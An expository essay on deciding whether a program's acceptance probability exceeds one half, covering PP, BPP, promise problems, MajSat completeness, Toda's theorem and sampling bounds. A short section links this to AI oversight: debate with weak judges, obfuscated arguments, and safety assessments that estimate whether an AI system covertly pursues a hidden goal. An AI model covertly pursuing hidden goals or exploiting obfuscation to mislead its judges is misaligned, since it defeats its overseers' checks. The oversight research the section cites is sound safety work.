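# Deciding whether a probability exceeds a threshold: exact questions, gapped questions, and what proofs and debates can check

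## The question, the margin and the complexity classes involved

Complexity theorists classify problems by the time, memory and other resources needed to solve them. In one family of problems, a program flips coins and answers yes or no, and the task is to decide whether its probability of answering yes is greater than one half. The difficulty depends on how close to one half that probability can be. If it can be arbitrarily close, nobody knows an efficient method, and most researchers expect that none exists. If it always differs from one half by at least a fixed amount, it is enough to run the program repeatedly and count its answers.

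A circuit with three input bits is large enough to show the problem. The circuit outputs the second bit when the first is 1 and the third bit when the first is 0, and it accepts an input when it outputs 1. It accepts 001, 011, 110 and 111, so three fair coin flips produce an accepted input with probability 4/8. This is exactly one half, so the acceptance probability is not above one half. If the circuit is changed to accept 000 as well, the probability rises to 5/8, which is above one half. Someone who had tried every input except 000 could not have told the two circuits apart.

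One can try all eight inputs when there are three bits, but 100 bits give 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a single input changes the probability by less than 10⁻³⁰.

### The margin and the gap

The acceptance probability of a circuit with n random bits is the number of accepting inputs divided by 2ⁿ. We compare it with a threshold, here one half. The margin is the distance between the two, which is 0 for the first circuit above and 1/8 for the second. The exact threshold question is whether the probability exceeds the threshold, with no assumption about the margin. Because acceptance probabilities are multiples of 1/2ⁿ, a circuit's probability can exceed the threshold by as little as 1/2ⁿ.

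The gapped version assumes that the margin is always at least 1/6, so every circuit accepts with probability at most 1/3 or at least 2/3. A solver then only has to decide which of these two ranges the probability is in. Both three-bit circuits violate the assumption, since 4/8 and 5/8 lie between 1/3 and 2/3, while a circuit that accepts 6 of 8 inputs satisfies it.

Complexity theorists call a question of this kind a promise problem. *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography* (Even, Selman and Yacobi, 1984) defines a promise problem as a pair of conditions, a promise Q and a property R. An algorithm solves the problem if, on every input x for which Q(x) holds, it stops and answers yes exactly when R(x) holds. On inputs that break the promise, it may answer anything. For the gapped threshold question, Q is "the margin is at least 1/6" and R is "the acceptance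 probability is above one half". The circuit that accepts 4 of 8 inputs breaks the promise, so either answer is acceptable.

Even and colleagues allowed an algorithm to answer anything on excluded inputs for a practical reason: they were studying how hard it is to break a cipher. An attacker's algorithm that recovers the message from every genuine ciphertext has broken the cipher completely, even if it produces "garbage" on strings that nobody would ever send. Requiring correct behaviour on those strings too would make a worthless cipher look secure. According to the survey *On Promise Problems* (2005), approximation later became one of the main uses of the idea, under the name "gap problems".

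### P, NP and #P

A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the length of its input. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers runs in polynomial time because it takes about n² steps, but trying all 2ⁿ inputs of a circuit does not. Theorists call polynomial-time programs "efficient".

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time without flipping coins. One example is deciding whether a given circuit accepts a given input, which a program can do by running the circuit on that input.

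NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a circuit accepts at least one input. Finding such an input may be very hard, but checking it takes a single run of the circuit. The NP question is therefore whether the circuit's acceptance probability on a random input is above zero.

#P (pronounced "sharp P") contains functions, whose answers are numbers. Each function counts the solutions that some polynomial-time check accepts. For the circuit above, the #P answer is 4. Leslie Valiant introduced the class in 1979 in order to describe the difficulty of the permanent, a relative of the determinant in which every term has a plus sign. Lance Fortnow, in *Counting Complexity*, describes the change from NP to #P as a change from asking whether a solution exists to asking how many do.

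Janos Simon's *On the Difference Between One and Many* (1977) uses two graph problems to show that counting can be much harder than finding. The first concerns spanning trees, which are sets of links that connect all the points of a network without forming a loop. It is easy to tell whether a network has a spanning tree, and a nineteenth-century theorem of Kirchhoff's makes it easy to count them. In the second problem, each link has a positive or negative number, and the goal is to find a closed route whose numbers add up to less than zero. It is easy to tell whether such a route exists, but telling whether a network has a given number of them is as hard as the hardest problems in NP.

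### PP and BPP

Both classes concern programs that flip coins. Let M be a program that takes an instance x and a string r of random bits, runs in time polynomial in the length of x, and outputs 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). Write p(x) for the fraction of strings r on which M accepts. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class if some such M meets these conditions on every x:

| | PP | BPP |
|---|---|---|
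| The correct answer is yes | p(x) > 1/2 | p(x) ≥ 2/3 |
| The correct answer is no | p(x) ≤ 1/2 | p(x) ≤ 1/3 |
| Values that p(x) never takes | none required | everything between 1/3 and 2/3 |

PP and BPP use the same kind of program, with the same running time and coins. BPP also requires that the probability of acceptance never fall between 1/3 and 2/3, which leaves a gap of 1/6 on each side of one half. Any program that meets the BPP condition also meets the PP condition, so every BPP problem is a PP problem. The numbers 1/3 and 2/3 are a convention. Hempel (2006), in *Randomized Algorithms and Complexity Theory*, uses 1/4 and 3/4 and gets the same class, because repeated runs widen any fixed gap.

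A typical PP problem is MajSat, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true under more than half of all assignments of true and false to its variables. A typical BPP problem is deciding whether two algebraic expressions, such as (x + y)(x − y) and x² − y², are the same polynomial. One substitutes random numbers from a large enough range for the variables, and if the polynomials differ, the results will very probably differ too.

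Hempel calls PP algorithms useless in practice and BPP algorithms the true randomized algorithms. A PP program may be right with a probability only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ above one half, which is hardly better than a coin flip. Researchers conjecture that BPP equals P, so randomness may not add much power to efficient computation. Primality testing, long the standard example of a BPP problem, turned out in 2002 to be in P.

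### Reductions, complete problems and oracles

A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. Simon used one to show that questions about other thresholds can be turned into questions about one half. For example, the question of whether the three-bit circuit accepts more than 2 of its 8 inputs can be translated by adding a fourth bit. When that bit is 0, the new circuit behaves like the old one; when it is 1, the new circuit accepts a fixed set of 6 of the remaining 8 strings. If the old circuit accepts c inputs, the new one accepts c + 6 out of 16, which is more than half exactly when c is greater than 2. Other thresholds only require changing the size of the fixed set. The same method works when a tie counts as a yes, since "at least 4 of 8" means "more than 3 of 8".

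Suppose a circuit on three bits accepts c of its 8 inputs. A new circuit takes one extra bit, accepts whenever that bit is 1, and runs the original circuit when it is 0. The new circuit accepts c + 8 of 16 strings, which is more than half exactly when c is above zero. This translates the NP question of whether a circuit accepts any input into the exact threshold question, so every NP problem lies in PP. The difficulty is now in detecting a small margin. If a circuit on n bits accepts a single input, the new circuit accepts with probability 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, and detecting the excess over 1/2 shows that the original circuit accepts some input.

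A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it. An efficient method for one complete problem would therefore give an efficient method for every problem in the class. Deciding whether at least one input satisfies a circuit is complete for NP, and MajSat is complete for PP.

BPP is unusual in that it may have no complete problems, as Hempel notes. Because of the gap, a polynomial-time program with coins defines a BPP problem only if its acceptance probability avoids the middle band on every input, and no general procedure can tell which programs meet this condition. PP has no such condition, so every polynomial-time program with coins defines a PP problem. The natural candidate for a BPP-complete problem, "does this program accept this input with probability above one half?", includes programs that violate the condition. If the condition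 is made a promise, the resulting promise problem is complete for the version of BPP that admits promise problems.

An oracle is a black box that answers any question of a certain kind in one step. With an oracle for exact threshold questions, we can count a circuit's accepting inputs by binary search. For the three-bit circuit, we ask whether it accepts at least 5 inputs (no), at least 3 (yes) and at least 4 (yes), so the count is 4. Each question halves the range, so a circuit with n input bits takes at most n + 1 questions, or 101 if it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. Conversely, an oracle that counts accepting inputs settles any threshold question in one step. PP and #P are therefore equally powerful as oracles, although a PP oracle returns a single bit and a #P oracle returns a number that can have many digits.

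### Where the names come from

John Gill introduced PP and BPP in his 1972 doctoral thesis and in papers of 1974 and 1977. *On Randomized Computational Models and Complexity Classes* (Antonelli, Dal Lago and Pistone, 2024) traces the definitions through these texts. Gill wanted a formal model for the new randomized algorithms, which included the primality tests of Michael Rabin and of Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen. These tests were faster than any known method that didn't use randomness. His model was the probabilistic Turing machine, an idealized computer that sometimes tosses an unbiased coin to choose its next state. Such a machine "recognizes" a set of inputs if it gives the right answer with probability above one half. Gill defined PP (probabilistic polynomial time) as the class of sets that these machines recognize in polynomial time, and BPP as the class that they recognize in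 polynomial time "with bounded error probability".

In a 1975 thesis, Simon described a threshold machine, which accepts an input when the number of its accepting computations exceeds a stated threshold, and then proved that polynomial-time threshold machines recognize the same sets as Gill's probabilistic machines. These sets form the class PP, which Simon called k-NP and later mNP, though neither name lasted.

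Gill's names for PP and BPP have stuck, but Fortnow argued in the blog post *Complexity Class of the Week* (2002) that "Probabilistic Polynomial-Time" would suit BPP better, because a PP machine may need exponentially many trials before anyone can tell acceptance from rejection with reasonable confidence. He suggested "Majority-P" for PP, since all that matters there is whether accepting computations outnumber rejecting ones. The suggested name is a good guide to the class, which depends on an exact majority whether or not the computations are described in terms of coin flips.

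### Why oversight researchers care

In AI oversight, the threshold question arises informally when a human or AI judge has to decide whether a claim is more likely true than not. In the experiments of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the claim is that a stronger model's answer is correct, and the judge is a weaker model. Often the claim rests on many uncertain parts. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a safety assessment as an estimate of the probability that a new AI system is not covertly pursuing a hidden goal. They warn that the pieces of evidence behind it share assumptions and methods, so their errors are correlated. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) gives an example from the theory of legal proof that shows how dependence between claims can change the answer. Two independent claims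 with probability 0.7 each are both true with probability 0.49, just under one half, but if the claims are always true or false together, the probability is 0.7. The paper adds that this difference may not matter in court where the law asks only that each claim meet the standard separately. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) treat human judgment as an oracle, which answers questions but whose inner workings can't be analysed. They hold that a judge should distrust any argument that depends very precisely on how many imprecise subclaims combine, and they contrast such arguments with the claim that most published studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies do, the margin above one half is one sixth, and critical flaws in any smaller share of the literature would not change the verdict.

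## Why the exact question is PP-complete

Without a guaranteed margin like the one in the drug example, the threshold question is as hard as any problem in PP. It is easy to show that the question is in PP, for both circuits and formulas. A program picks a random input (or assignment) and accepts if the result is 1, so its acceptance probability is exactly the fraction of inputs (or assignments) that give 1. Showing that every other PP problem can be translated into the threshold question takes more work.

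### Circuits

Every problem in PP has a program M that defines it. On an instance x, M reads a random string r, runs for at most t steps, and accepts or rejects. Theorists usually take M to be a Turing machine, which has a tape of memory cells and changes only the cell under its reading head at each step. A table can record M's run, with one row for the tape at each step. Each cell's contents depend only on that cell and its two neighbours in the row before, so a small circuit, the same everywhere in the table, can compute them. About t² copies of this circuit, joined row by row, make a larger circuit that simulates M.

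We now write the bits of x into the top row as constants and leave the bits of r as inputs. The circuit accepts r exactly when M accepts x with coins r. It therefore accepts a fraction p(x) of its inputs, which is above one half exactly when the answer for x is yes. We can build the circuit without running M or knowing p(x), because we only need to write down t² small pieces, which takes polynomial time.

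This translation preserves the acceptance probability and therefore the margin. If M is a BPP program, every circuit the translation produces from M keeps the margin of 1/6.

### From circuits to formulas

MajSat takes a logical formula as input, so the circuit must first be converted into one. If a gate's output feeds into several other gates, direct conversion repeats that gate's expression in each place. With many layers of gates, this repetition can make the formula exponentially large. The standard remedy is to give each gate its own variable.

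Call the inputs of the three-bit circuit a, b and c. It outputs b when a is 1 and c when a is 0, which takes three gates: g = a AND b, h = (NOT a) AND c, and o = g OR h. Let φ be the formula that joins four conditions with AND:

- g is true exactly when a and b are both true;
- h is true exactly when a is false and c is true;
- o is true exactly when g or h is true;
- o is true.

For any values of a, b and c, the first three conditions hold exactly when g, h and o have the values the gates compute. The last condition then holds exactly when the circuit accepts. So φ has 4 satisfying assignments, one for each accepted input. Each condition can be written as an AND of clauses with at most three terms each, where a clause is an OR of variables and negated variables. For instance, the condition on g becomes (¬g ∨ a), (¬g ∨ b) and (g ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b).

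Stephen Cook used an encoding of this type in 1971 to show that satisfiability is NP-complete. That result only requires φ to have a solution whenever the circuit accepts some input. Counting needs the one-to-one match, because if some accepted inputs extended to two satisfying assignments and others to one, the number of solutions would not determine how many inputs the circuit accepts. In *PP is Closed Under Truth-Table Reductions*, Fortnow and Reingold rely on the fact that Cook's proof makes the number of satisfying assignments equal the number of accepting computations.

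### Moving the threshold back to one half

The encoding preserves the number of accepted inputs but changes the fraction. The circuit accepts 4 of 8 inputs, while φ has six variables and is true under 4 of 64 assignments. "More than half of the inputs" therefore becomes "more than 4 of the 64 assignments", which is not a MajSat question because the threshold is no longer half.

Simon's padding with an extra bit works here too. Suppose φ has N variables and c solutions, and the question is whether c is greater than T. The extra bit becomes a switch variable z, and the fixed set becomes a second formula χ with exactly 2ᴺ − T solutions. The combined formula ψ, which is φ when z is true and χ when z is false, has

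c + 2ᴺ − T

solutions among its 2ᴺ⁺¹ assignments, which is more than half exactly when c is greater than T.

For the three-bit circuit, χ needs 64 − 4 = 60 solutions. The clause "at least one of a, g, h and o is false" has 60, because it fails only when all four are true, which happens in 4 assignments, one for each combination of b and c. Together φ and χ give 4 + 60 = 64 solutions out of 128. This is exactly half, so the answer is no, as it was for the circuit. If φ had one more solution, the total would be 65 and the answer would be yes.

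A single clause works whenever T is a power of two, as it always is when the original question was about half of a circuit's inputs. For other thresholds, χ can be the condition that the N variables form a binary number less than K. Exactly K assignments satisfy this condition. For K = 5 and three variables, the formula is "x₁ is false, or x₂ and x₃ are both false", which has 4 + 1 = 5 solutions. Such a formula needs only about N symbols, however large K is.

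This completes the proof for MajSat. We can write ψ as an AND of clauses by adding ¬z to every clause of φ and z to the single clause of χ. All but one of the resulting clauses have at most four terms. The long clause matters because *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time* (2021) gives a fast algorithm for "at least half" when every clause is short.

### Other thresholds, ties and complements

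The same kind of padding extends the hardness result from one half to any other fixed threshold between 0 and 1. For a threshold of 3/4, the new program flips a fair coin, accepts on heads, and runs the original circuit on tails. If the original circuit accepts with probability p, the new program accepts with probability 1/2 + p/2, which is above 3/4 exactly when p is above 1/2.

A threshold of 1/3 is slightly more awkward, because fair coins only produce fractions whose denominators are powers of two. The program flips a coin, runs the circuit on heads, and accepts with some probability q on tails. Its acceptance probability (p + q)/2 is above 1/3 exactly when p is above 2/3 − q. Ideally q would be 1/6, which would put the cutoff for p at 1/2, but coins cannot produce 1/6. Since p is always a multiple of 1/2ⁿ, rounding 1/6 down to a multiple of 1/2ⁿ works too. With three input bits, q is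 1/8. A circuit that accepts 4 of its 8 inputs then gives a program with acceptance probability 5/16, which is below 1/3, and a circuit that accepts 5 gives 6/16, which is above it.

The question is not known to be as hard as PP when the threshold is 0 or 1. Deciding whether a probability is above 0 is the NP question of whether any accepting input exists, and deciding whether it equals 1 is the question of whether no rejecting input exists.

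Some definitions of PP use "at least one half" instead of "above one half". The class is the same, because a small change to the program removes all ties. Suppose a program uses n coins. Whenever it is about to accept, the modified program flips n + 1 more coins and rejects if all come up heads. This multiplies the acceptance probability by 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. A probability of exactly 1/2 drops below 1/2, while the next possible value, 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ, stays above it. The circuit that accepts 4 of 8 inputs goes from 1/2 to 15/32, and the one that accepts 5 of 8 goes from 5/8 to 75/128, still above one half.

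Without ties, it is easy to show that PP is closed under complement, meaning that swapping the yes and no answers of a PP problem gives another PP problem. Swapping "accept" and "reject" in the program turns a probability below one half into one above it. Nobody knows whether NP is also closed under complement. A satisfying assignment proves that a formula has a solution, but there may be no short proof that a formula has none.

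### Two threshold questions in one

Gill left open whether the AND of two PP questions is also a PP question. In 1991, Richard Beigel, Nick Reingold and Daniel Spielman finally proved that it is. Their method shows that a single exact comparison can encode the AND of two others.

The surplus of a program is the number of its accepting random strings minus the number of its rejecting ones. With ties removed, the surplus is positive when the answer is yes and negative when it is no. If two programs have surpluses a and b, a program that runs both and accepts when they agree has surplus ab. A program that picks one of the two at random and runs it has surplus a + b, provided both use the same number of coins. Combining these constructions gives programs whose surpluses are polynomials in a and b, and the task is to find an expression that is positive only when a and b are both positive.

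The product ab fails, since two negative numbers also have a positive product. If a and b could only be 1 or −1, then a + b − 1 would work, because it is 1 when both are 1 and negative otherwise. But a surplus can be as large as 2ⁿ, so a large positive a could outweigh a negative b. Beigel and colleagues therefore replaced a and b by S(a) and S(b), where S is a ratio of two polynomials that stays close to 1 for every x from 1 to 2ⁿ and close to −1 for every x from −2ⁿ to −1. They built S from a polynomial with zeros at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Every positive x in the range is close to one of these zeros, relative to its size, so the polynomial is much smaller in absolute value at x than at −x, and comparing the two values gives the sign. The resulting ratio u/v can be replaced by the product uv, which has the same sign.

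Fortnow and Reingold extended the method from AND to every polynomial-time rule for combining answers. If a program writes down a long list of PP questions before receiving any answers, then combines the answers in polynomial time, the result is still a single PP question. They also allowed a fixed number of rounds, with the questions in each round depending on earlier answers. Their theorem does not cover a number of rounds that grows with the input, which counting requires.

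### From a single bit to an exact count

The earlier translation that put NP inside PP turns an n-variable formula φ with #φ solutions into a program that accepts with probability 1/2 + #φ/2ⁿ⁺¹. PP is closed under complement, so it also contains the opposite questions, such as whether a formula has no solution. *Complexity Class of the Week* lists further classes inside PP. Leonard Adleman, Jonathan DeMarrais and Ming-Deh Huang showed that PP contains every problem that a quantum computer can solve efficiently with bounded error. John Watrous showed that this remains true when the computer also receives a quantum state as a proof to check.

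The binary search that counted the inputs of the three-bit circuit also finds #φ. "Does φ have at least k solutions?" is a PP question even when k is part of the input, because a comparison formula can move any threshold to one half. By the last question, only two candidates for #φ remain, and they differ by one. After the shift to one half, the oracle must distinguish two probabilities that differ by 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.

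A polynomial-time program can solve the same problems with a PP oracle as with a #P oracle. This is written P^PP = P^#P, with the oracle in the superscript. Fortnow remarked that he had never found the paper that first proved this equality. Similarly, computing the permanent is #P-complete, and deciding whether it is at least a given number is PP-complete.

### Toda's theorem

An NP question has the form "is there a y that passes this check?" Some natural questions need a "for all" after the "there is". For example, a circuit has an equivalent with at most 100 gates if there is a circuit of that size that agrees with it on all inputs. The polynomial hierarchy consists of all questions with a fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for all", followed by an efficient check. NP is on its first level, and the small-circuit question is on its second.

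Seinosuke Toda proved in 1989 that polynomial-time programs with a PP oracle can answer every question in the polynomial hierarchy (PH ⊆ Pᴾᴾ). As an intermediate step, the proof uses parity, the problem of deciding whether the number of solutions is odd or even.

Toda started from a method of Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani for finding out whether φ has a solution. The method adds random conditions to φ, each requiring that an even (or an odd) number of variables in some random set be true. Each condition removes about half of the solutions. If φ has any, then after the right number of conditions there is a fair chance that exactly one remains, so the number of solutions is odd. If φ has none, the number stays at zero, which is even. The right number of conditions is unknown, but there are only about n possibilities to try. A program with coins and a parity oracle can therefore decide satisfiability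 with small error. Parity questions nested inside parity questions reduce to a single parity question, so Toda could repeat the step for each further layer of the hierarchy.

The next step removes the coin flips. For each random string r, let c be the number whose parity matters. Replacing c by 4c³ + 3c⁴ turns a multiple of m into a multiple of m², and a number one less than a multiple of m into one less than a multiple of m². We start with m = 2, which separates even from odd, and repeat the replacement, squaring m each time, until m is larger than the number of random strings. Each even count has then become a multiple of m, and each odd count one less than a multiple of m. We add up the results for all random strings. The remainder when the sum is divided by m gives the number of strings that led to an odd count, and the answer depends on whether those strings are a majority. The sum is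 itself a #P count, so one query to a counting oracle is enough.

The query must return the exact value, because an estimate of the sum accurate to within a millionth of a percent could still give no information about the remainder.

In 2026, Fortnow found a new way to prove the parity half of the theorem. He explains in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that a new pseudorandom generator by Eshan Chattopadhyay and colleagues made the proof possible, and that the AI model Claude wrote out the details.

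Toda's theorem gives the main reason to think that PP is larger than BPP. If the two were equal, a polynomial-time program with a PP oracle could replace each oracle call with a BPP program, repeated often enough that all the answers together are very probably right. The result would be a BPP program, so Pᴾᴾ would lie in BPP, and by Toda's theorem so would the entire polynomial hierarchy. But Michael Sipser, Péter Gács and Clemens Lautemann showed in the 1980s that BPP lies in the second level of the hierarchy, so every higher level would collapse to the second. Most theorists expect the levels to be distinct, so they reject the assumption that PP equals BPP. If PP equalled P, the hierarchy would collapse to P, and P would equal NP.

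A PP program errs with probability below one half, and repeating it can make errors as rare as one likes, but the number of repetitions needed depends on how far below one half the error probability is, and can be exponential. Gerlach and Mennicke (2024), in *Complexity Theory Exercise 10*, ask students to find the error in an argument that overlooks this and concludes that every PP problem is in BPP.

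### What theorists have proved and what they believe

The collapse argument is evidence, not proof, because nobody has shown that the levels of the hierarchy differ. P is contained in BPP, which is contained in PP, but a proof that any two of the three differ would be a major discovery. The separations proved so far are much weaker. Eric Allender showed that PP differs from the class of problems solvable by efficiently generated constant-depth circuits of threshold gates. In 2002, Fortnow still listed it as an open question whether PP differs from the class of problems solvable in logarithmic memory.

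Two results from late 2026 are closely related to this question. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability takes time 2ᶜⁿ, for some fixed c above zero, even when clauses have only three terms. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm also counts the solutions of formulas with short clauses. An exact count answers every threshold question about such a formula. Apart from a polynomial factor, the algorithm runs in time 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n), which grows more slowly than any 2ᶜⁿ but faster than any polynomial.

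The gain is smaller for circuits because the formula φ has a variable for every gate as well as every input bit. The algorithm beats trying all 2ⁿ inputs only when the circuit has few gates per input bit. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every formula a computer could store.

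In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP. This means that algebraic circuits, which can only add and multiply, cannot compute the permanent with a polynomial number of operations, though they can compute the determinant. The permanent is #P-complete, but the result does not prove that exact counting is hard for ordinary programs. Those can also inspect the individual bits of a number and act on them, and algebraic circuits may be much weaker because they cannot. Fortnow wrote on 24 November, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), that it was still unknown whether a polynomial-time program can compute #P functions. By the binary search argument, whether P equals PP was also open on that date.

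A proof that P ≠ NP would also prove that P ≠ PP, since NP lies inside PP. On 3 December, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he believes P ≠ NP and expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, had lowered his probability for P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the October refutation, then raised it to 96% after the November proofs. Anyone who gives P ≠ NP a probability of 96% has to give P ≠ PP at least as much. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. They also quote a later post in which Aaronson felt that a proof "is not far".

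Even that proof would not separate PP from BPP, because NP might lie inside BPP without lying inside P. If BPP equals P, as most researchers conjecture, this cannot happen and the two separations are the same. In October 2026, OpenAI proved the corresponding conjecture for programs with logarithmic memory, showing that random coin flips do not let them solve any additional problems.

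## How sampling answers the question when there is a gap

Suppose we are promised that a circuit's acceptance probability is at least ε away from one half. To find out which side it is on, we can run the circuit N times on fresh random inputs and answer yes if it accepts in more than half of the runs.

A circuit that accepts 6 of its 8 inputs has an acceptance probability of 3/4, so a single run gives the right answer three times in four. With three runs, the majority is right if all three accept (probability 27/64) or exactly two do (another 27/64), which adds up to 84%. With 21 runs the majority is right 99.4% of the time.

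### The error bound

An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 applies to the average of N independent random quantities, each between 0 and 1. The probability that the average falls at least ε below its expected value is at most exp(−2Nε²), and the same bound holds for exceeding it by at least ε. Here each run counts as 1 if the circuit accepts and 0 if it rejects, so the expected average is the acceptance probability p. If p is at least 1/2 + ε, the majority can be wrong only when the average falls at least ε below p, which happens with probability at most exp(−2Nε²). The same argument with the directions reversed covers the case where p is at most 1/2 − ε.

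The error bound for a majority vote also has a short direct proof. Let the acceptance probability be p = 1/2 + ε, and consider any sequence of N results in which at least half are rejections. Its probability is a product of N factors, each either p or 1 − p. At least half of them are 1 − p, the smaller value, so the product is at most (p(1 − p)) to the power N/2. There are at most 2ᴺ such sequences, so their total probability is at most (4p(1 − p)) to the power N/2. Since 4p(1 − p) = 1 − 4ε², and 1 − u is never more than exp(−u), the total is at most exp(−2Nε²).

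The bound is loose. For 21 runs at a margin of 1/4, it limits the error probability to 7%, while the true figure is 0.6%. But it holds for every N and for circuits of any size.

To get the error down to 1%, it is enough that exp(−2Nε²) = 1/100, which gives N = ln(100)/(2ε²), or about 2.3/ε².

| Margin ε | Runs for 1% error |
|---|---|
| 1/6 | 83 |
| 0.1 | 230 |
| 0.01 | 23,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.3 million |
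| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

A margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. Extra confidence requires far fewer additional runs, because the number of runs grows only logarithmically as the permitted chance of error shrinks. Reducing that chance from 1% to one in a million triples the number of runs.

### Why fewer runs are not enough

No better way of using the results would change the 1/ε² law. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.51 or 0.49, and someone has to tell which from the flips. In 100 flips, the average number of heads is 51 in the first case and 49 in the second, but the actual number typically varies by about 5 in either direction, which hides the difference. In 10,000 flips, the averages are 5,100 and 4,900, and the typical variation is only 50. The difference between the averages grows in proportion to the number of flips, N, while the variation grows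 in proportion to √N, so the difference becomes visible once N is around 1/ε².

The majority rule is the best possible rule for these two coins, because the order of the flips carries no information and the first coin is more likely exactly when heads outnumber tails. The minimum number of flips for a 1% error is therefore the number at which the majority rule's error falls to 1%, which is about 1.35/ε², or 13,500 for these coins. With a tenth as many flips, any rule is wrong at least about 23% of the time on at least one of the two coins. Hoeffding's figure of 23,000 is less than twice the minimum.

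This lower bound covers methods that only run the circuit and look at the results. A method that also reads the circuit's description might do much better. Showing that no efficient method of that kind answers the exact question would require proving that PP is larger than BPP.

### Tiny margins

A circuit with 40 random bits can have an acceptance probability of 1/2 + 2⁻⁴⁰, which is as close to 1/2 as it can get without equaling it. Sampling at this margin takes 2.8 × 10²⁴ runs, according to the table, while trying every input takes only 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹². At a billion runs per second, sampling would take almost 90 million years and trying every input about 18 minutes. For 40 bits, sampling needs fewer runs only when the margin is above about 1.4 millionths.

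This is why repetition cannot turn every PP program into a BPP program, although the false proof in Gerlach and Mennicke's exercise assumes it can. A BPP program needs a single polynomial limit on the number of runs that works for all inputs of a given length, but a margin of 2⁻ⁿ requires on the order of 2²ⁿ runs. Far fewer runs help very little. At a margin of 2⁻⁴⁰, for example, the majority of a million runs is right with a probability of about 0.5000000007.

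Such margins are typical of random functions and don't only occur in circuits built to be difficult. If a fair coin decides independently for each of the 2ⁿ inputs whether the function accepts it, the number of accepted inputs is 2ⁿ/2 on average, with a standard deviation of half the square root of 2ⁿ. The acceptance probability is this number divided by 2ⁿ, so its standard deviation is 2 to the power −(n/2 + 1). For n = 20 this is about 0.0005, and about two thirds of all functions on 20 bits have an acceptance probability closer to 1/2 than that. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share with an acceptance probability at least 1/6 away from 1/2 is below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰⁰. At a margin of 0.0005, sampling needs almost ten million runs, while the function has only about one million inputs.

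Most random functions have no small circuit, so they may be a poor guide to the circuits that people write. But small circuits can have the same margin. For example, a circuit with ten AND gates and a parity check can split 20 input bits into ten pairs and accept if the number of pairs with two 1s is odd. Anyone who reads this circuit can calculate its acceptance probability with a line of arithmetic. Each pair has two 1s with probability 1/4, so the probability of an even number exceeds the probability of an odd number by (3/4 − 1/4)¹⁰ = 1/1024. The acceptance probability is therefore 1/2 − 1/2048, a margin of about 0.0005.

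### How small the guaranteed gap can be

The definition of BPP has a gap of 1/6 on each side of one half, but a much smaller gap gives the same class. Suppose a polynomial-time program's acceptance probability is always at least 1/q(n) away from one half, where n is the input length and q is a polynomial. The majority of 2.3 × q(n)² runs is then right 99% of the time. These runs take polynomial time in total, so the problem is in BPP. For example, with 100-bit inputs and a gap of 1/n², the number of runs is 230 million. That is slow, but the number of runs grows only as n⁴, whereas with a gap of 2⁻ⁿ it grows exponentially.

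The same calculation shows that, with the standard gap of 1/6, about 12.5n runs bring the error probability below 2⁻ⁿ for an n-bit input. For a 100-bit input, that is about 1,250 runs. Leonard Adleman used this in 1978 to show that a fixed string can replace the coin flips for all inputs of one length. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs of length n gets a wrong answer from fewer than one in 2ⁿ random strings. Together, the inputs therefore cannot rule out every string, so at least one string gives the right answer on all of them. Adleman's argument shows that this string exists but gives no fast way to find it.

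Someone has to prove that a program has a gap. For the test of whether two algebraic expressions are the same polynomial, the proof comes from the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. If each variable takes a random value from a set of s numbers, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree with probability at most d/s. With s = 3d, the test therefore detects a difference with probability at least 2/3. For example, (x + y)² and x² + y² differ by 2xy, which has degree 2, so six values are enough. If x and y are each a random whole number from 0 to 5, the expressions agree only when x or y is 0, which happens in 11 of 36 cases. If the polynomials are the same, the test never reports a difference, so the probability that it reports one is either 0 or at least 2/3.

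### Estimating the probability

The fraction of runs that accepted also gives an estimate of p. Hoeffding's bound applies to errors in both directions, so the estimate is off by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2Nε²). About 26,500 runs are enough to estimate p to within 0.01 with 99% confidence. This error is additive, meaning it is measured as a difference, and the number of runs needed is the same whether p is 0.5 or 0.001.

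Estimating a circuit's acceptance probability to within a fixed additive error, such as 0.1, is at least as hard as any problem in BPP. The table construction from the PP-completeness proof turns a BPP program and its input into a circuit that accepts with probability at least 2/3 if the answer is yes and at most 1/3 if it is no. An estimate within 0.1 is then above 0.56 in the first case and below 0.44 in the second, so it determines the answer.

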